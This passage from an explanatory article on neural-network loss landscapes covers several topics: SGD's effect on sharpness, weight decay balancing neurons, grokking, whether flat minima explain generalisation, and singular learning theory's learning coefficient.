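The sharpness is now 8.5 and the trace 18.7, although the network computes the same function.

Xu and colleagues solve this problem for linear networks of any depth. The final trace doesn't depend on the starting weights, so training raises the trace if it starts below that value and lowers it if it starts above. The final trace is the lowest possible only if the noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across outputs, and it grows without limit as the noise becomes more unequal. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, the trace stopped rising.

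They found the same pattern in fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers, with both squared error and cross-entropy. They suggest that it could contribute to rising sharpness in language models, because words like "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs. Their theory covers only small step sizes, so it can't describe the edge of stability, and they note that large steps might suppress the effect.

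SGD can also converge to sharper minima for other reasons. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructs a loss with four minima on which SGD converges to the two sharper ones.

### Weight decay balances each neuron

Weight decay adds (γ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. Under gradient flow, this penalty shrinks each neuron's imbalance as e^(−2γt). The imbalance is therefore zero at every minimum of the penalised loss, so each neuron's outgoing weights have the same norm as its incoming weights and bias together. Weight decay thus removes the rescaling directions from the flat set.

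For the one-neuron network with finite steps, each step multiplies the imbalance by (1 − ηγ)² − η²r². Starting near (2, ½) with η = 0.1, the ways of reducing the imbalance compare as follows:

| Training | Steps to halve the imbalance |
|---|---|
| Exact label, no penalty | never |
| Weight decay with γ = 0.001 | about 3,500 |
| Labels of 1.5 or 0.5 at random | about 280 |
| Normalised steps of length 0.1 | about 230 |

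Weight decay doesn't remove every flat direction. If the same example has two ReLU neurons with positive weights instead of one, the penalised loss is smallest when both neurons are balanced (aᵢ = wᵢ) and a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ = 1 − γ. The minima therefore satisfy w₁² + w₂² = 1 − γ and form a quarter circle, along which the neurons contribute different proportions of the output.

### When does weight decay isolate the minima?

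Milne (2019), in *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks*, gives a condition under which every minimum is isolated. Inside an activation region, the Hessian of the squared error is JᵀJ/n plus a term proportional to the errors, and only the second term can have negative eigenvalues. If the errors are small enough, weight decay outweighs it and the penalised loss curves upward in every direction. Milne considers networks with H hidden layers, one output and no biases, trained on inputs of length at most R. The condition is

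√L · M^(H−1) < γ / (√2 · H(H + 1) · R),

where L is the loss without the penalty, and M is the largest factor by which any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. All local minima that satisfy it are isolated.

The only local minimum that can satisfy this condition is the one with all weights at zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by 1 + t multiplies the network's output by the same factor. At a minimum, the loss has zero slope in t, so the benefit of a larger output exactly offsets the larger penalty. This implies that, at every minimum with nonzero weights, √L · M^(H−1) is at least γ/(√2 · R), which is at least twice Milne's limit. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any useful trained network is isolated, although some are, such as the penalised one-neuron network described earlier.

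Milne's experiments are consistent with this. In 1,000 runs with two hidden neurons, a target of x/4 and γ = 0.4, on average 87% of the loss decrease took place where the condition holds. But the penalty in these runs is so strong that the best network outputs zero. For larger networks, Milne found it hard to satisfy the condition while keeping good test performance.

### Grokking

Weight decay can also move the weights along flat directions that change the function. This may explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data quickly but does well on new data only much later. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described grokking in a small transformer trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock.

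Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that gradient flow with very weak weight decay has two phases. The weights first follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay, until they are close to a set of minima. They then move along this set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. This movement becomes noticeable after a time of about 1/γ, where γ is the weight decay coefficient. With γ = 0.001 and a step size of η = 0.1, that is about 10,000 steps.

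Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reaches the same conclusion and illustrates it with a linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained only on the example 1 + 1 = 2. Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits this example. From (−1, 1), the weights move quickly to about (0, 2), which predicts 2x₂. Weight decay then moves them along the line towards (1, 1), which adds any two numbers correctly. In Musat's runs, the training loss was very low after about 10 steps, while the test loss took a few hundred steps to fall. Weaker weight decay gave a more accurate final result but took longer.

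The set of minima is usually curved in a neural network, but the mechanism is the same. Musat proves that near the zero-loss set, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to the set, so only weight decay moves the weights along it. The proof assumes that the network is smooth and that the Jacobian of the training outputs has full rank. In small ReLU networks trained on modular addition, Musat compared the actual updates with the direction that reduces the norm fastest along the set. The two agreed best while the test loss was falling.

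The theorem of Boursier and colleagues doesn't guarantee that the test loss falls, since that depends on whether the lower-norm solution is better on new data. It also assumes that the weights stay bounded without weight decay, which excludes cross-entropy training on data that the network can separate. In classification, grokking can happen without weight decay, though it tends to come later and more gradually. In regression, Boursier and colleagues know of no case of grokking without weight decay.

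## Do flat sets of minima help explain generalisation?

The existence of flat sets doesn't by itself explain why trained networks generalise, meaning that they do well on data they weren't trained on. In the 1,201-parameter network with 200 training examples, moving along 901 of the zero-loss set's 1,001 dimensions generally changes the function. All these functions fit the training data, but some predict well elsewhere and others badly. An explanation based on flat sets needs a further claim, and researchers have made three:

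- training tends to end at zero-loss weights that generalise well;
- minima with low sharpness generalise better than sharp ones;
- a flat set with more dimensions marks a simpler function, which should generalise better.

Training may favour low sharpness, and low sharpness may help generalisation, but either claim could be true without the other.

### Does training favour large regions?

The volume hypothesis is that training is more likely to end in low-loss regions that take up more of weight space. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) distinguishes this from the claim that minima in larger regions generalise better. Some earlier evidence favours the volume hypothesis. On small versions of the MNIST digit images, networks found by guessing weights at random until some fit the data generalise about as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

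Fan and colleagues measured the region around a trained network by moving its weights in 500 random directions and recording how far they could go before the training loss exceeded 0.1. In N dimensions, volume grows as the Nth power of these distances, so small differences in distance become very large differences in volume.

One experiment compared networks trained only on correctly labelled images with networks trained on the same images plus some mislabelled ones. The latter networks also fit the correct images, but generalised badly and usually lay in much smaller regions of weight space. The small size of these regions could be why ordinary training doesn't find such networks.

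Fan and colleagues then varied the amount of correct data. A network trained on all 60,000 digit images classified 97.7% of the test images correctly, while one trained on only 60 images classified 67.5% correctly. When they computed the loss on the 60 images alone, the region around the worse network was much larger. This fits the volume hypothesis, since training on 60 images finds the larger region, but it contradicts the idea that larger regions generalise better. More data changes which region is largest, because weights that fit 60 images usually don't fit the next thousand.

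For a fixed data set, small batches again led to larger regions and better generalisation, as did sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights. On two small problems, a spiral classification task and modular arithmetic, networks trained with enough data ended up in smaller regions than networks trained on still more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions may together have occupied more space than a few large ones.

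### The case for low sharpness

The original argument, made by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997, is that if the loss stays low over a wide region, we can round the weights coarsely without harming the fit, so the network takes fewer bits to describe. There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the training data by luck. If we fix the coding scheme before seeing the data, a standard bound guarantees with 95% probability that the test error of a classifier described in b bits exceeds its training error by at most √((b ln 2 + 3)/(2n)), where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, the bound is 19 percentage points for 1,000 bits and 9 points for 250 bits.

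In 2017 Nitish Keskar and colleagues added experimental support. They measured how much the loss could rise within a small neighbourhood of the trained weights, and found that training with small batches led to less sharp minima and better test results than training with large batches.

### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used rescaling to challenge this argument. Moving the one-neuron network from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises its sharpness from 2 to about 100 without changing its error on new data. They prove that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, rescaling any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can make the largest Hessian eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

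Measuring flatness by volume has the same problem as measuring it by curvature. Rescaling a small box of low-loss weights around a minimum gives another box of low-loss weights. If the two layers have equally many weights, the new box has the same volume, and a large enough factor makes the two boxes disjoint. Repeating this gives infinitely many disjoint boxes, all in one connected low-loss region, so the region has infinite volume. If the layers have different numbers of weights, a single rescaled box can be as large as we like. Every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers is therefore equally flat by this measure.

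The objection has limits. Rescaling can raise sharpness without bound, but it can't lower it below a floor, which is 2 on the hyperbola. This floor is the same for all rescaled copies, so it could still predict test error. Training also doesn't reach all copies equally often. For example, weight decay balances each neuron.

The precision argument also holds if we count significant digits. At both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), changing either weight by 1% changes the output by 1%, so the two networks need their weights to the same number of significant digits. This suggests measuring changes relative to the size of each weight.

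### Measures that rescaling doesn't change

One such measure multiplies each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights it refers to. At a minimum of the one-neuron loss, the Hessian has rows (a², 1) and (1, w²). Multiplying the top-left entry by w², the bottom-right entry by a², and the other two by aw makes every entry 1, because aw = 1. The largest eigenvalue is then 2 everywhere on the hyperbola. In a larger network, rescaling a neuron changes the weights and the second derivatives by inverse factors, which cancel.

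Other measures achieve the same in different ways:

- The Fisher–Rao norm uses the sum, over all weights, of each weight times the loss's slope in that weight. For the one-neuron network this is 2aw(aw − 1), which depends only on the product aw.
- Relative Flatness, which Henning Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, combines the curvature in the last layer's weights with the dot products of those weights.
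- *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses an entropy of the Hessian. The paper reports a strong correlation with generalisation, and better results from penalising this measure during training than from existing sharpness-aware methods.

*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that some corrected flatness measures account for the rescaling of whole layers but still change if we rescale individual neurons.

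### How well do these measures predict generalisation?

In 2019 Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested how well more than 40 measures predicted generalisation in over 10,000 trained networks. Two measures that combined sharpness with the size of the weights had rank correlations with generalisation of only 0.36 and 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that combining sharpness and complexity into one number had hidden how useful they were. They kept the two measures separate and compared only pairs of networks in which one was both less sharp and less complex than the other. That network should have the smaller generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss), and they counted how often it didn't. If the measures carried no information about the gap, this would happen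 about half the time.

They measured sharpness either by the trace of the rescaling-invariant Hessian or by the average rise in loss after changing every weight at random by about half its size. They measured complexity by the norm of the weights or by the "function norm", the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The table shows the share of wrong predictions.

| Networks | Weight norm, Hessian | Weight norm, large changes | Function norm, Hessian | Function norm, large changes |
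|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Four architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

For most networks, the loss at a distance from the minimum predicted generalisation much better than the curvature at the minimum did. Measuring curvature by the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace made little difference. Curvature at the minimum determines whether a direction is flat, so these results give little support to explanations based on exactly flat directions. The WideResNet results remain unexplained.

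The function norm worked well with either kind of sharpness, so much of the predictive power may come from the size of the outputs. This may be because, with cross-entropy, the loss on a misclassified image grows with the network's confidence, so larger outputs raise the test loss even if the number of errors stays the same. A measure can therefore predict the gap in loss without predicting test error.

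*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) finds that regularised image classifiers often end at sharper minima than unregularised ones, yet generalise better and give more reliable confidence estimates. The paper compares networks trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, and measures sharpness using the Fisher–Rao norm, Relative Flatness and the average rise in loss under small random changes to the weights. Less sharp minima went with smaller generalisation gaps among networks trained without regularisation, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM.

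The classifier's confidence could also explain part of this. The Fisher–Rao norm shrinks to zero as a classifier becomes certain of every training label. Regularisation usually prevents such certainty, so it can raise the measured sharpness without making the function worse.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained small classifiers on synthetic data and moved the classes closer together. Sharpness rose, although the networks still classified new data perfectly. A function with a tight boundary between classes needs precise weights, whether or not the network has memorised its training data.

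The evidence from language models is no clearer. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that ordinary sharpness did not reliably indicate how well GPT-2 generalised. With the AdamW optimiser, sharper models tended to have smaller gaps between training and test loss.

### What low sharpness guarantees

Correlations can't settle whether low sharpness causes good generalisation, but there are theorems for simple networks. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) identifies three situations for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In the first, the least sharp networks provably generalise. In the other two, some of the least sharp networks don't generalise. In one of these, training methods that minimise sharpness also fail to generalise, but in the other they still find networks that do.

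Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, study how much protection low sharpness gives. They consider networks with one hidden layer, squared error, and a sharpness of at most 2/η, the limit for gradient descent with step size η. For such networks they bound the sum over neurons of

(outgoing weight) × (length of incoming weights) × g,

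where g depends on the training data. Apart from a few other factors, g is the square of the share of examples for which the neuron is on, or off if that is smaller. At an exact fit, the sum is at most half of the sharpness minus one.

The bound limits neurons that split the data evenly, but hardly limits those that are almost always off. If one neuron is on for half the examples and another for 1%, the squares of these shares differ by a factor of 2,500. Sharpness is an average over examples, so a neuron that is on for very few adds little to it even if its weights are large.

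High-dimensional data allow many such neurons. If the inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, g is roughly (1 − t)^(d+2) for a neuron whose kink lies at distance t from the centre, where d is the input dimension. At t = 0.9 this is 0.001 in one dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten. Liang and colleagues cover the ball's surface with separate caps, whose number grows exponentially with d, and give each cap a neuron that is active only there. Each neuron can be large without raising the sharpness much. Many caps contain almost no training data, so there is little information about what the function should do there.

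Low sharpness therefore does guarantee generalisation, but the guarantee weakens quickly with dimension. Networks with small weights, as weight decay favours, don't have this problem. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are the factors by which the data must grow to halve the generalisation gap:

| Input dimension | Low sharpness: enough data | Low sharpness: least possible in the worst case | Small weights: enough data |
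|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,096 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 4.2 million | 45 | 16 |
| 100 | 6 × 10⁶⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 16 |

Liang and colleagues also saw the effect when they trained a network of 2,048 neurons on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with 10 inputs. With a large step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, the sharpness stayed around 2.2, and each neuron was active on at most 10% of the data. The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the variance of the label noise, as we would expect if the network had memorised the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, all the neurons stayed active and the error was about 0.055.

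Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) prove in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that if the inputs lie in a few m-dimensional subspaces, the guarantee depends on m instead of the input dimension d. For m = 2, 256 times as much data is enough to halve the gap, however many coordinates the inputs have.

At the other extreme, if all inputs lie on a sphere, low sharpness does not guarantee generalisation. Each example can have its own neuron, with a kink that separates it from all the other examples and an outgoing weight that produces the right label. Such a network can fit random labels. If the labels lie between −1 and 1, suitable rescaling keeps its sharpness below about 1 + 2.83/n for n examples, which is 1.014 for 200 examples. The output bias alone makes the sharpness at least 1, so this network's sharpness is close to the minimum for a network of its kind.

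### What Josz's definition selects

Josz ranks minima by how much the loss can vary within a small ball around each minimum, which also works at the kinks of ReLU. For (aw − 1)², this ranking selects (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In matrix factorisation, where XY should equal a matrix M, it selects exactly the solutions in which the largest singular values of X and Y (the largest factors by which they stretch a vector) both equal the square root of M's largest singular value. Smaller singular values can remain unbalanced. For example, if M is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the two factors of the smaller entry can be 1 and 1, 2 and ½, or anything in between. All these solutions have the same product XY, so choosing between them can't affect generalisation.

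The definition can also favour inactive neurons. One example is the model x₂ReLU(x₁x) + x₃, a neuron with an output bias, trained on a single data point with input 1 and label 1. Josz proves that its flat minima are the points where x₃ = 1 and either x₁ is negative, or x₁ is zero and x₂ lies between −1 and 1. At all of these points, the neuron outputs zero on the training example and the bias alone fits the label.

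When x₁ is negative, the neuron is on for negative inputs, where there are no data. At input −1 the network outputs 1 + x₂|x₁|, which can be any number. These minima are equally flat, yet they make different predictions. The definition makes "flat minimum" precise for ReLU networks, but a flat minimum in this sense needn't generalise.

### Counting dimensions instead of curvature

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives the number of flat directions a role of its own. It concerns Bayesian learning, which starts from a prior probability density φ over the weights and reweights it according to how well each setting fits the data. Suppose the loss L is the average negative log-likelihood, as cross-entropy is. The free energy is then

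F = −log ∫ e^(−nL(θ)) φ(θ) dθ,

and of two regions of weight space, the one with the lower free energy has the higher probability after training.

For large n, only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum L₀ matter. If the volume of weights with excess loss below ε shrinks like ε^λ, this region has a volume of about n^(−λ), so

F ≈ nL₀ + λ log n.

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. At a Morse–Bott minimum with k curved directions, the weights can move about √ε in each curved direction, so the volume is proportional to ε^(k/2) and λ = k/2. Flat directions add nothing to λ. More degenerate minima have smaller coefficients. For x⁴, the width is proportional to ε^¼, so λ is ¼, compared with ½ for x². For u²v², λ is ½, but the crossing of the two axes multiplies the volume by log(1/ε).

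The coefficient also determines how well Bayesian learning generalises. Adding one example raises the free energy by the loss of the Bayesian prediction on that example. Since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n, the expected test loss exceeds the best achievable by about λ/n.

In the network with 1,201 parameters, a function that needs all 100 neurons generally has 1,101 curved directions, so λ is 550.5. If the true function needs only 50 neurons and the other 50 have outgoing weights of zero, each working neuron has 11 curved directions, each spare neuron has one, and the output bias adds one. The total is 601, so λ is 300.5. A spare neuron has only one curved direction because changing its outgoing weight raises the loss but changing its incoming weights doesn't. With 10,000 examples, the expected excess loss falls from 0.055 to 0.030. In this sense, a larger flat set corresponds to a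 simpler function, and a Bayesian learner benefits from it without knowing in advance how many neurons the function needs.

Rescaling has little effect on this comparison, because each working neuron has one rescaling direction whatever function the network computes. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives a case where only symmetries lower λ below half the number of parameters. In certain networks with polynomial activations, λ is half the number of parameters minus half the dimension of the symmetry group, even at some singular functions where one would expect a lower value.

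### The local learning coefficient

Edmund Lau and colleagues extended the theory to individual local minima by counting only the volume near each one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the resulting local learning coefficient doesn't change under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Rescaling is such a change, so the objection of Dinh and colleagues doesn't apply. The coefficient is ½ at every point of the hyperbola aw = 1, however sharp the minimum is there.

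We can't compute the volume directly for a large network, but we can estimate λ with noisy gradient descent. The noise keeps the weights moving near the trained solution, and they reach each setting with probability proportional to e^(−nβL), where β is usually 1/log n. Each curved direction adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss. With k curved directions, multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives k/2, which is λ.

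*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that exact values of the local learning coefficient are known for deep linear networks, so estimates can be checked against them. It also reports Lau and colleagues' finding that estimates for deep networks reflect differences in effective complexity caused by common training choices. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each point along a training run as a separate small Bayesian model, and cites several studies that used this approach to track what networks learn.

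*Patterning* (2026) uses the coefficient to predict which of several equally accurate solutions Bayesian learning prefers. The preference can also override small differences in loss. Suppose two regions have coefficients of 300 and 550, and the loss in the second is lower by 0.01. With n = 10,000 examples, the first has the lower free energy, because its advantage from the smaller coefficient, 250·log(n)/n, is 0.23, which exceeds the 0.01 difference in loss. With a million examples this advantage falls to 0.003, so the second region has the lower free energy.

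One objection to using this theory to explain deep learning is that its formula for the free energy holds as the number of examples n grows with the network fixed, while many networks have more parameters than examples. With 200 examples, λ/n for the 1,201-parameter network would be 2.75, which is too large to be a useful prediction.

Nearly flat directions cause a related problem. At its global minimum, Kühn and Rosenow's ReLU network has 440 curved directions, of which 377 are nearly flat. Its true coefficient is half the number of curved directions, or 220. Until there are enough data to detect the small curvatures, however, the network behaves as if its coefficient were about 32. An estimate made with a realistic number of examples can lie anywhere between these values, so it can't be used to count the directions that are exactly flat.

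The coefficient also doesn't measure how wide the low-loss region is at any particular loss. For example, 10⁸x⁴ has a smaller coefficient than x², but its low-loss region is narrower until the excess loss falls below 10⁻⁸. In a study of grokking, Fan and colleagues used a fixed loss threshold of 0.01 and found that the volume around a network learning modular arithmetic shrank steadily as its test accuracy rose. At that threshold, the growing precision of the solution may reduce the volume more than any fall in its coefficient increases it.

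Training doesn't sample weights in proportion to their Bayesian probability. Gradient flow preserves each neuron's imbalance, and gradient noise vanishes at an exact fit, so training can stop at a point that Bayesian sampling would almost never produce. A low coefficient can therefore explain why trained networks generalise only if training also favours regions where the coefficient is low.
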